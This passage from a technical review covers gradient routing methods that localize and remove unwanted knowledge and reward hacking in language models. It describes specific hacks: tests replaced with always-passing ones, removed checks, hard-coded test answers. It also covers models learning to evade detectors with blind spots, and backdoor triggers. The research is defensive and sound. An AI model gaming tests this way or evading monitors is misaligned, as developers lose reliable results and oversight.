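The model trained with SGTM had to relearn biology almost as if it had never seen it. But it started slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, which could have slowed it down. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM then needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some knowledge only superficially.

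Matching a filter is a good result for routing, but other training methods can do better than filtering. *DETER* measured how much medical text a billion-parameter model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, while a filtered model that was also trained against medical text throughout pretraining needed 2.1 million. The study did not test routing, so it is unclear whether combining routing with this training would help.

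### Routing after the model has trained

Developers often discover bad data only after they have trained on it. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, adapt routing to this situation for image classifiers. The method has four steps:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the finished model.
2. Train the original parameters to stop reproducing the wrong labels on the bad examples that the developer has found.
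3. Fine-tune on all the data, including the bad examples. Each image uses its own random subset of the new neurons, except that all the known bad images share one subset.
4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared subset is meant to capture whatever the known bad images have in common. During the third step, the method also keeps training the original parameters against the known bad images, so that they don't relearn the unwanted content from undiscovered ones.

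In one test, an attacker had added a trigger to some images to make the model assign them all to the same class. The developer knew about only half of these images. Before the repair, the original parameters gave the attacker's label 99% of the time. After five passes through the data, they gave it about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. With the new neurons attached, the model still gave the attacker's label. Retraining from scratch without the known images would not have worked as well, because a model can learn such a trigger from the remaining half.

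Schoepf and colleagues also varied the share of bad images the developer had found, from 10% to 100%, and tested random wrong labels and swaps between two classes as well as triggers. On average, the repaired model correctly labeled 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% for a model retrained without the corrupted images the developer had found. Both were about 90% accurate on clean images. These were small classifiers, so the result shows that late routing can work in principle but gives little evidence about language models whose unwanted behavior is spread over many kinds of text.

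### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest language models in these experiments. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields many versions of the model.

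GRAM is deliberately less strict than SGTM. In the main experiments, text on a restricted subject always updated the module for that subject, and half the time it also updated the rest of the model. The researchers varied this share in a small model trained on stories, and measured ability as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. Raising the share from 0% to 100% improved general ability from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised ability on the restricted topics, with their modules turned off, from 0.69 to 0.89.

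Absorption matters most in the test where Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM ran and updated every module on the unlabeled half, while the other methods treated that half as ordinary text.

| Method, with half of the labels missing | Restricted subjects (lower is better) | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
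| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Add-ons trained after filtered pretraining | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GRAM removed considerably more, but with every module off, the model still predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Part of that ability comes from general knowledge of language, which no method should remove. The test also worked well only after the researchers made the modules much smaller. Labels were missing at random and none were wrong, so the model still had plenty of text correctly marked as safe.

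With complete labels, all three methods performed about equally well at 800 million parameters. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM and the add-ons stayed close to filtering, and all three methods removed restricted subjects more thoroughly as the models grew. These results show that routing can perform about as well as filtering at 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. The experiments with larger models assumed accurate labels, so they don't test whether leakage keeps falling.

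Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage when labels are missing to absorption, but say nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and had not used GRAM in any production model when it announced them.

Nearly all the language-model results here are based on loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP, and a model that predicts biology articles badly could still answer some questions about them. Roland and colleagues did not test how further training to follow instructions affects a routed model. Users could presumably restore some of the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt, as they could with filtered models.

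The experiments also removed subjects and languages from fixed collections of text, where the model couldn't influence which bad examples the detector missed. It can in reinforcement learning, and Ward and colleagues tested routing in that setting with a detector that always misses certain hacks.

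## Does routing survive a detector with systematic blind spots?

Routing can remove hacks that the detector never flags, but not always. GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), a reinforcement learning method from Ward and colleagues, removed most hacking in nearly every test. It failed in one environment after the researchers swapped which forms of hacking the detector could and could not catch. Nobody yet knows exactly why it works elsewhere.

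### One training step

GRAFT freezes the parameters of an existing language model and adds two adapters, which are small groups of new neurons next to the existing ones in every layer. The developer will deploy one adapter and delete the other. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Ward and colleagues trained, the two adapters together increased the parameter count by about 0.7%.

Each training step has four parts:

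1. The model writes rollouts for the target task with both adapters switched on, and the environment rewards them as usual.
2. The detector flags some of the rollouts. This doesn't change their rewards.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the removable adapter, at double strength.
4. The model writes some extra rollouts with the removable adapter switched off, and these update only the kept adapter. They are called anchor updates.

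For a rollout in the first part with gradient *g*, the kept adapter receives (1 − *m*)*g* and the removable adapter receives (1 + *m*)*g*, where *m* is 1 if the rollout is flagged and 0 otherwise.

The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, but these separated the two kinds of behavior less well. Two LoRA adapters change the same weight matrix *W*, which becomes *W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, every unflagged rollout would give both the same gradient, so they would tend to learn the same things. New neurons have their own weights and can develop differently.

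### Keeping the detector out of the reward

The doubling in step 3 stops the detector from acting as a hidden penalty. Both adapters affect what the model writes during training, so a rollout that updates both changes its behavior about twice as much as a rollout that updates only one.

Suppose each update to one adapter raises the log-probability of a hack by 0.1. A hack that the detector misses updates both adapters and gains 0.2. Without doubling, a flagged hack with the same reward would gain only 0.1, as if its advantage had been halved. After 50 updates for each form, the probability of the missed form relative to the flagged one would have grown by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 150. The model would have learned to evade the detector even though no reward had changed. With doubling, both forms gain 0.2, assuming the two adapters are the same size.

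The researchers used the optimizer Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Adam would normally cancel the doubling of the removable adapter's gradients because the estimate would double too. It would also undo some of the protection for the kept adapter. If flags removed nine tenths of that adapter's gradient, Adam would enlarge the remaining tenth about tenfold, including any part that came from missed hacks. GRAFT therefore estimates gradient size from the gradient that training would have produced without routing.

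The advantages need a correction too. GRAFT computes them as

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group's unflagged rollouts) / standard deviation of the whole group.

In the group of four from the introduction, the ordinary advantages are +1 for the honest solution and the hack and −1 for each of the two failures. If the detector flags the hack and the hack no longer updates the kept adapter, the other three advantages add up to −1, so on balance the kept adapter would learn to avoid what the model writes. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed model less stable. With the new formula, the honest solution and the hack still have equal advantages, now +1.33, and each failure has −0.67, so the advantages of the three unflagged rollouts add up to zero.

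Anchor updates train the model to work without its removable part, as the trusted group does in SGTM. Ideally, the anchor tasks resemble the target task but offer no way to cheat.

### Three hacks and a detector for one

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles in Countdown-Code. The prompt contains a solution file and a test file, and the model returns edited versions of both. It earns the full reward if its solution passes its own version of the test, which allows three kinds of hack:

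- replacing the test with one that always passes
- removing the check that each number appears exactly once
- changing the numbers or the target to make an easier puzzle

The detector flags every hack of the first kind and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included some hacking, so that the model would find the hacks more consistently. The model then hacked in 4.7% of rollouts and used a test that always passes in 2.0%. The detector's recall therefore started at about 43%, almost the same as in the running case, but all of its misses came from blind spots.

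| Training | Hacking after training | Performance on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| No intervention | Most rollouts | Far below the starting model |
| Penalty on flagged rollouts | About 26%, by removing the check | Not above GRAFT's by a clear margin |
| Both adapters, no routing | About 22% | Similar to GRAFT |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 0.4% | 77.8% |

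The penalty eliminated the hack that the detector could catch, but the model learned another one. The result was similar at every penalty size, as the deterrence condition predicts when the detector's recall for one form of hack is zero. A developer who could see only the reward and the flagged hacks might not notice the new hack. When Ward and colleagues ranked the models other than GRAFT by reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks, a penalized model that hacked in 28% of its rollouts came first.

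With both adapters on, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts. Deleting the removable adapter left almost no hacking of any kind. The anchor tasks were LeetCode programming problems. Training on them alone improved the puzzle results only slightly, so they can't explain most of the gain.

However, this experiment doesn't show what happens when a model often uses the hacks that the detector misses. Even with both adapters on, the other two kinds of hack never became common. Replacing the test already earned the full reward, so switching to another hack couldn't increase it. Under the penalty, replacing the test was no longer worthwhile, and removing the check became the better option.

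The researchers also compared GRAFT with two methods that encourage the bad behavior during training and then take the encouragement away. Preventative steering uses a vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other method, which uses an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". Both methods reduced hacking on the puzzles but didn't eliminate it, and both did worse than GRAFT on the real task.

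The comparison may slightly favor GRAFT, because the researchers tuned its learning rate separately, while inoculation prompting used the rate from training without an intervention. When they changed the environment so that only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and puzzle-solving. Models could then learn the real task from the other half, and every method performed about equally well on it.

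### Six small environments

A second set of experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks. One task is the object questions from the introduction, where the detector misses the word "indeed". In each task, half of the prompts allow a hack. The last column of the table gives the detector's recall before training, calculated from the paper's rounded hack rates. These recall figures are very rough where hacks were rare.

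| Task | Rewarded hack | Form the detector misses | Recall before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more often | Other words between the repeats | 33% |
| Add two numbers | "Indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Any of these without "indeed" | 81% |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Extra characters between the entries | 30% |
| Answer questions about objects | The same four words | "Indeed" alone | 20% |
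| Answer questions about cities | The same four words | Any of these without "indeed" | 59% |
| Answer questions in a persona | Flattering words | Any of these without "beautiful" | 33% |

Unlike the models trained with penalties or filtering, the GRAFT model didn't learn to prefer the forms of hacking that the detector missed, although it learned to hack while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, it hacked less than the models from any other method and did better on the real tasks than the starting model.

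GRAFT also relied partly on a penalty, however. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they ran a fifth of the rollouts in the same environment with the removable adapter off and penalized flagged hacks. The detector therefore affected the reward for the deployed version of the model, although much less than in ordinary penalty training. Without any anchor updates, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

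In another test, the anchor updates used only prompts that did not allow hacking. The deployed model never hacked, even with 16 ordinary rollouts for every anchor rollout. Penalties did not eliminate hacking in five of the environments, even when half of the rollouts came from the anchor prompts. However, the anchor prompts may themselves have taught the model the real task.

### How few hacks can the detector catch?

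The researchers then made the detector miss some of the hacks it could normally recognize, lowering recall on those forms from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. The detector still never caught the other forms, so its overall recall was lower than these figures. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every recall level, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at 10%. But it often did worse than the penalty on the real task.

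The simple model of absorption from the previous section gives a less optimistic prediction. In that model, *k* is the strength of the behavior in the kept part and *r* its strength in the removable part. A missed hack now raises *k* and *r* equally, while a flagged one raises only *r*, by twice as much. With recall *R*, the kept part ends up with

*k* = (1 − *R*)/2.

This is 0.28 for the running detector and 0.45 at a recall of 10%, and would be 0.5 if the detector caught nothing. A detector with 10% recall should therefore do little better than training two adapters and deleting one. The actual results may have been better because the penalty in the anchor updates also discouraged hacking, or because what the model learned from flagged hacks applied to a wider range of behavior.

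Which form of a hack the detector can recognize may also matter more than random misses. In the addition environment, the detector normally flags answers that contain "indeed" and misses answers that contain only the other three words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. Swapping the groups made little difference in the city and persona environments. The researchers think this is because the detector still caught a substantial share of the hacks there.

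In the addition environment, the swap lowers the detector's recall before training from 81% to roughly 19%. Initial recall alone doesn't predict success, though, because GRAFT worked on the questions about objects, where recall began at only 20%. Recall on the hacks that the model uses later in training may matter more. The researchers had designed the original environments so that a model trained without intervention would often use a form the detector could catch. The swap may have removed that condition for addition, leaving the removable adapter with few flagged hacks to learn from.

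A developer can't easily check this condition, because measuring the detector's recall on the hacks that emerge during training requires another way to find the hacks it misses.

### When hacking crowds out the real task

GRAFT lets the model hack freely during training, so the model may stop attempting the real task. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the researchers removed an instruction that helped the model recognize the prompts where hacking was impossible. The model then copied the unsorted list on every prompt, even those where copying earned no reward. No rollout contained a sorted list, so neither adapter could learn to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made copying less rewarding.

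GRAFT can also lose skills the model did learn. Honest rollouts update both adapters, and some of what the model learns from them may end up in the adapter the developer deletes. Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT often did worse on the real task than penalties. In some of the small environments, the deployed model began to hack less only after the reward had stopped rising, so a developer who stopped training when the reward leveled off would have deployed a model that still hacked.

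A developer with several detectors can combine penalties and routing, using some detectors for each. Penalizing the most common hack might allow more honest attempts, but it could also push the model toward hacks that no detector catches.

### Coding agents with 20% of hacks labeled

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on stronger models' recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts were reward hacks. The researchers labeled a random 20% of the hacks (10% of the data) and left the rest of the data unlabeled. About 44% of the unlabeled attempts were hacks. A random 1% of the unlabeled data served as anchors, so a few hacks updated the kept adapter with the removable one switched off. The researchers consider this safer than in reinforcement learning, where the model could respond to such updates by producing more hacks.

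The evaluation ran the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt to find a way around the intended solution.

| Model | Hacking when the prompt asked for it |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning | About 30% |
| Fine-tuned with every hack filtered out | About 30% |
| Both adapters, no routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered one and hacked in none of 99 attempts, even though the labels covered only a fifth of the hacks. But each method had only one training run, and even for this one model, zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 3%.

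Without the prompt, the results were unclear. All the methods except ordinary fine-tuning and filtering out the labeled hacks had hack rates below about 5%. GRAFT had one of the lowest rates, but so did the version without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT.

GRAFT also reduced hacking below the level of the original model, which is odd because perfect filtering did not. One possible reason is that the removable adapter pushed so strongly toward hacking that the kept adapter had to push back to fit the honest examples. Deleting the removable adapter would then leave only the push against hacking. Adding too much of a vector had the same effect in the earlier example of preventative steering. The researchers note that ignoring an explicit request to hack isn't always desirable, because the model is failing to follow its user's instructions.

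This experiment also doesn't test a blind spot. The unlabeled hacks were a random sample, so they had the same mixture of forms as the labeled ones.

### Inoculation with an adapter

If a removable adapter protects the kept one mainly by supplying the bad behavior during training, a developer could train the removable adapter first and then freeze it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inoculation Adapters*. They train a LoRA adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the task data. They delete the first adapter before deployment.

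In one test, the task data was reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be misaligned, so its training data included none of the sports advice. The adapter suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned to answer in French about equally well with either method.

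The method needs examples of the trait, which can come from unrelated conversations, but it doesn't need a detector to sort the task data. In six of the tests, adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as adapters trained on the task's own prompts. An adapter trained on a different trait gave much less protection than one trained on the matching trait, and a frozen adapter with random weights gave none.

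An adapter can also supply behavior that no prompt can produce. In another test, the task data was French text in a cipher the model hadn't learned. An inoculation prompt could not make the model use the cipher, so it failed to prevent the model from learning it. When trained with an adapter that already used the cipher, the model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the task data contained no unencoded French.

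Across nine tests in five model families, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits most strongly but also blocked more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants use trainable gates to weaken the frozen adapter on some inputs. These preserved more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers chose three of the nine tests because they expected inoculation prompting to struggle there.

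Adapters may leave fewer hidden triggers than prompts do. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling an inoculation prompt can bring the suppressed behavior back. In three tests, Riché and colleagues saw this after inoculation prompting, including with prompts that told the model not to be malicious. They found no new triggers after training with the basic adapter, and a search with an automated auditor found none either. The gated variants had some triggers, but these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

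Inoculation adapters differ most from GRAFT in reinforcement learning, where nobody has studied them. The summary *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* (2026) predicts that an attached adapter would distort exploration, because the model would misbehave from the start and generate its training data that way. GRAFT's removable adapter starts with no effect and learns only the hacks that the model finds. This may suit developers who have no examples of hacking in advance, but it also exposes the kept adapter to hacks the detector misses before the removable one has learned much.

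### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues propose three ways in which GRAFT might limit what missed hacks teach the kept adapter.

*Preempted exploration* means that the model writes fewer of the hacks that the detector misses, because it gains little by looking for them if a flagged hack already earns the full reward. This is the most likely explanation for the Countdown result, in which the missed forms never became common. It can't explain the 32B experiment, where the data was fixed, or the small environments in which the model kept using missed forms throughout training.

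*Inoculation* shrinks the update from each missed hack. Suppose a model either hacks, with probability *p*, or doesn't. The gradient of log *p* with respect to the model's preference for hacking is 1 − *p*. If the removable adapter raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.95, this gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.05. But in reinforcement learning, the model also hacks more often as *p* rises, so the average effect per rollout, *p*(1 − *p*), falls only from 0.09 to about 0.05 if the advantages stay the same. Inoculation should therefore protect the kept adapter more in training on a fixed dataset than in reinforcement learning.

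*Absorption* means the kept adapter receives a smaller share of each update. Hacking features that already exist in the removable adapter may grow stronger instead of new ones forming in the kept adapter. Cloud and colleagues originally hypothesized a combination of absorption and inoculation.

The evidence doesn't clearly distinguish between the last two. In the 32B experiment, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter that the researchers trained on the labeled hacks and then froze. This suggests that a fixed source of hacking isn't enough to explain GRAFT's success, but the comparison had only one run per method. In a discussion of their method, the inoculation adapter team recalled one test in which training the adapter further suppressed the unwanted trait only slightly more and greatly weakened the wanted one. Training the removable part further may therefore help only when the detector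 controls which examples update it.

The evidence for absorption is weaker still. Shilov and colleagues found that unwanted text had larger gradients in the removable part of a pretrained model. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar separation in their small environments, but gradient size did not clearly distinguish the two adapters. They describe these checks as exploratory and did not publish the details.

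All three explanations work better if what the model learns from flagged hacks extends to other kinds of hacks, and there is some direct evidence that it does. The researchers gave the Countdown model LeetCode programming problems in a format that allowed cheating.

| Model | Hacking on LeetCode problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 9.9% |

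With both adapters on, the model mostly cheated by writing the visible test's expected answers into its code, a cheat that was impossible in the number puzzles. The removable adapter had therefore learned something more general than how to replace a test. But the effect depended on the prompt's format. In four of five variants that looked less like the training prompts, hacking stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's rate, and deleting the adapter lowered performance on the real task by 3 to 7 points.

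*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026), a related blog post, describes an attempt to use absorption with almost no labels by initializing two LoRA adapters from steering vectors. It concludes that this can work, but not under realistic conditions.

### Untested detectors

In their summary of *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning experiments used fixed rules with clear blind spots, and the model finished each task in a single response. The researchers also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often a developer would be better off with GRAFT. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

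A language-model judge's blind spots may be harder to describe than a fixed rule's, and they may change as the trained model's answers become longer or more complicated. GRAFT removes the incentive to evade the judge, but the model may still drift into hacks that the judge misses. A judge would also flag some honest work, which did not happen in the Countdown experiment. Every flagged rollout there was a hack, so the kept adapter never lost honest solutions to the removable one.

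## Which detectors are precise enough to gate updates?

A router can tolerate many misses if absorption works, but false alarms are a different problem. Most real detectors raise some false alarms, unlike the detector in Ward and colleagues' Countdown experiment.

### What a false alarm costs

When a detector wrongly flags an honest rollout, the developer later deletes whatever that rollout taught. Absorption can make this loss of learning worse. If the flagged rollout teaches the removable part a useful skill, the kept part has less of that skill left to learn from the honest work that updates both parts.

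The simple model of GRAFT from the previous section gives a rough idea of the loss. Let *k* now be the strength of a useful skill in the kept part. With a false positive rate of *F*, the kept part ends up with

*k* = (1 − *F*)/2.

This is 0.5 with no false alarms and 0.475 if the detector flags a random 5% of honest rollouts. In either case, anchor updates, which train the kept part alone, must supply about half of the skill, so a few random false alarms only slightly increase the amount they must supply.

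Systematic false alarms, the opposite of blind spots, do more harm. Suppose the detector flags every honest solution that includes its own tests. Then *F* is 1 for that habit and *k* is 0, so the deployed model never learns it unless the anchor tasks teach it. This can happen even when the overall false positive rate is low.

### Where to set the threshold

If misses do little harm but false alarms do significant harm, a router should flag only the examples it is most confident about and let uncertain ones update both parts, as in Selective Gradient Masking. The table shows how the threshold affects the running example's detector on 1,000 examples, 100 of them bad.

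| False positive rate | Good examples lost | Bad examples missed | Equivalent number that teach the kept part, if leakage is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 45 | 56 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 180 | 26 | 0.5 |

Under screening, moving from the strictest threshold to the loosest keeps another 54 bad examples from updating the model, but it also excludes another 171 good ones. Under routing, the same change flags the same 171 good examples, but the added protection is equivalent to blocking about one bad example.

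This calculation assumes that leakage stays as low as Shilov and colleagues measured. That is doubtful at the strictest threshold, where the removable part would have only 20 bad examples to learn from. In GRAFT's simple model, which is less optimistic, the strength of the bad behavior in the kept part falls from 0.40 at the strictest threshold to 0.13 at the loosest. A developer who doubts that absorption will work should therefore choose a looser threshold.

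Wong and colleagues recommend high recall even if it means many false alarms, but they studied penalties and screening, where every miss counts in full. Their experiments also show that a strict threshold isn't always available. Their judge graded rollouts in whole numbers, so they had only a few possible thresholds, and the strictest one they tested had a false positive rate of 2.1%.

### When hacks are rare

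Even a strict threshold may give poor precision if hacks are rare. The next table shows the highest recall the running detector can reach while keeping at least half of its flags correct.

| Share of examples that are bad | Highest recall with half the flags correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.09% | 0.01% |

The last row is the share of answers in which Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in the run_tests() environment before training. At that rate, the detector would have to miss all but one in 10,000 hacks for half of its flags to be correct. At the more practical threshold with 20% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 56 honest rollouts for every hack.

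Those false alarms take away only 1% of the honest work, so little useful training is lost. Their effect on the removable part is more worrying. If nearly all of its flagged examples are honest, it doesn't become better at hacking than the kept part, and nothing makes it absorb the hacks that the detector misses. Precision improves as hacking spreads, reaching 95% when half of the rollouts are hacks, but by then the kept part has learned from many hacks the detector missed. The Countdown experiment avoided this problem because its detector raised no false alarms.

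### A steering vector as the gate

In 2026, an independent researcher tried to route updates with almost no labels by using a steering vector as the detector. The researcher computed the vector from about 20 pairs of cheating and clean solutions to coding problems and trained Qwen3-4B in a smaller version of the run_tests() environment. To save time, the researcher included four hacks written by another model in each batch of about 32 rollouts during the first 30 steps.

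| Direction used by the gate | Hacking after deleting the removable part |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32.3% |
| Cheating versus clean solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random direction | 9.4% |

The vampire vector was a placebo, so its success exposed a flaw in the setup. All the injected hacks came from another model, while Qwen had written everything else. A gate could therefore separate out the hacks by which model wrote them, without detecting cheating, and almost any meaningful direction detected that difference. Injecting an equal number of honest solutions from the other model would have prevented this. The test also had only 32 prompts, so even the random direction's 9.4% amounts to about three answers.

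The researcher then trained a model without injected hacks, saved it when it had begun both to hack and to solve problems, and checked how well various directions sorted its own rollouts. The measure was an F-score that gives precision more weight than recall. With precision *P* and recall *R*, it is

F = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*).

A perfect detector has an F-score of 1. The running detector scores 0.48 at its usual threshold and 0.46 at the strictest one. The score also depends on how common the behavior is. A detector that flags everything scores 0.12 if 10% of examples are bad and 0.56 if half are, so F-scores can be compared only when they are measured on the same data.

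| Where the researcher measured the direction | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | Vampires versus werewolves | Fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients of the weights | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Inside the LoRA adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Output of the adapter | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

No direction computed without labels from the run scored above 0.5, and in the gradients the placebo beat the hand-written pairs. Full training runs confirmed that these vectors were not good enough to gate updates. The direction fitted to true labels reached 0.69, so part of the problem was finding the right direction. But even that direction makes many errors, which suggests that a single direction may not be enough. In the last two rows, the vector from the model's own pairs beat the one fitted to true labels,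 which suggests the scores are quite noisy.

The researcher chose a measure that favors precision because routing had coped well with false negatives. Shilov and colleagues varied both error rates in their experiment with bilingual stories, contrary to the researcher's remark that earlier papers on routing had never varied false positives. Their false positives were random, however, so the effect of systematic ones is still unknown.

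### Giving the adapters different starting points

The researcher also tried using the vector without a gate. Two LoRA adapters started from opposite signs of the cheating-minus-clean direction, and every rollout updated both. The researcher hoped hacking would develop in the removable adapter, which started on the cheating side. After training, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters on and 19.5% after the researcher reset the removable adapter to its starting values, a reduction of 63%.

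A control with the signs reversed hacked at almost the same rate, 22%. The gap of 2.5 percentage points is less than one answer on a 32-prompt test. If the vector had steered hacking into the intended adapter, reversing it should have left much more hacking in the part that remained. Most of the reduction may therefore come from removing half of what the model had learned, whichever half it was. When Ward and colleagues trained two adapters without routing and deleted one, the remaining model also hacked much less than one trained normally. The deployed model in the blog experiment solved only 17% of the problems.

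### Detectors built from gradients

A gate decides what to do with an example's gradient, so a developer could score the gradient itself. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, describe a detector of this kind called GRIFT. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the five layers that change the activations most, and attach a small LoRA adapter to each.
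2. For each of the model's answers, compute the gradient that would make the model more likely to write that answer, using only the adapters' parameters.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, then scale the result to length one. This is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and ask a strong language model to read the 16 answers nearest the center of each and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

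The fingerprint is a compressed representation of the update that a gate would block. The method needs only 32 examined answers per run, and nobody has to describe the loophole in advance.

The researchers tested GRIFT on math and coding problems whose prompts contained a disguised hint to the answer. If a model answered correctly with the right hint but not with a wrong one, they counted the answer as a hack, however convincing its reasoning looked. On code, GRIFT had an F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of about 0.8. A language model that read the reasoning scored only about 0.1, but it was an older model with 32 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do better.

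The math results show how quickly such a detector can fail.

| F1 on math problems | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of activations | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

By step 20, 92% of the answers were hacks, and the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of more equal size. Having very few hacks, as many reinforcement learning runs do at the start, would presumably cause trouble too. The last row is surprisingly low. A classifier trained on labels should do at least as well as unlabeled clustering of the same activations, so this one may have been poorly trained.

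For routing, the share of honest answers in the cluster that the method labels as hacking matters most. On math this was 36% at step 5 and 23% at step 15, and on code it was about 9%. More than 40% of the answers in the other cluster on code were hacks, so a router could let that cluster update both parts but shouldn't use it as the trusted group.

Wang and colleagues used GRIFT as a filter, not as a gate on every update. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers from the model, kept the correct ones that GRIFT classified as honest, and fine-tuned the model on those.

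| Accuracy without help from the loophole | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection of correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On math, 88% of the answers GRIFT selected passed the test with wrong hints. Selection helped, but closed less than half of the gap to a model trained without the loophole.

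Using GRIFT at every training step could take a lot of computation. The paper gives an average runtime of 2.8 minutes per sample. If that is right, scoring one batch of 256 rollouts would take about 12 hours of computation, roughly as long as one of Wong and colleagues' entire training runs.

### Forecasting what an update will do

All the detectors so far judge an example by its text or by the model's internal response to it. A gate could instead predict how learning from the example would change the model. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built such a gate for small agents that move through grids or control simulated robots.

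These agents learn from a store of past transitions, each recording a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. When a new transition arrives, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the transition and one without it. It then runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current estimates of reward and future value. The real agent stores the transition only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

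In one task, the agent should push a box up, but one tile gives a spurious 5 points, and collecting those points repeatedly moves the box down. The gate rejected the transitions that led to this behavior. In another version, where the bonus didn't interfere with pushing the box, the gate correctly accepted all the transitions.

If each copy's estimated score is within *ε* of its true score, the gate is guaranteed to reject every transition that lowers the true score by more than 2*ε* and accept every one that raises it by more than 2*ε*. For example, if *ε* is 1 and the copy without the transition has a true score of 10, its estimated score is at least 9. If the copy with the transition has a true score of 7.5, its estimated score is at most 8.5, so the gate rejects the transition. If its true score is 8.5, the errors could reverse the order of the two estimates. The guarantee doesn't provide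 a way to make *ε* small.

Across seven tasks with ten runs each, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the gate may explain only part of this result. When Opryshko and colleagues removed it and used a reward model frozen after pretraining, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

Several variations show what the gate depends on:

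- Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes behavior, and by the time behavior does change, the agent's own estimates already favor the hack.
- Rejecting every transition with an unexpected reward also blocked useful information.
- Punishing rejected transitions worked less well than discarding them. The punished examples stayed in the store and kept the forecast copies from learning the hack, so the gate could no longer detect where it would lead.
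- With no hack-free experience to learn from beforehand, the method did no better than ordinary training. In the box task, 300 steps of pretraining were enough.
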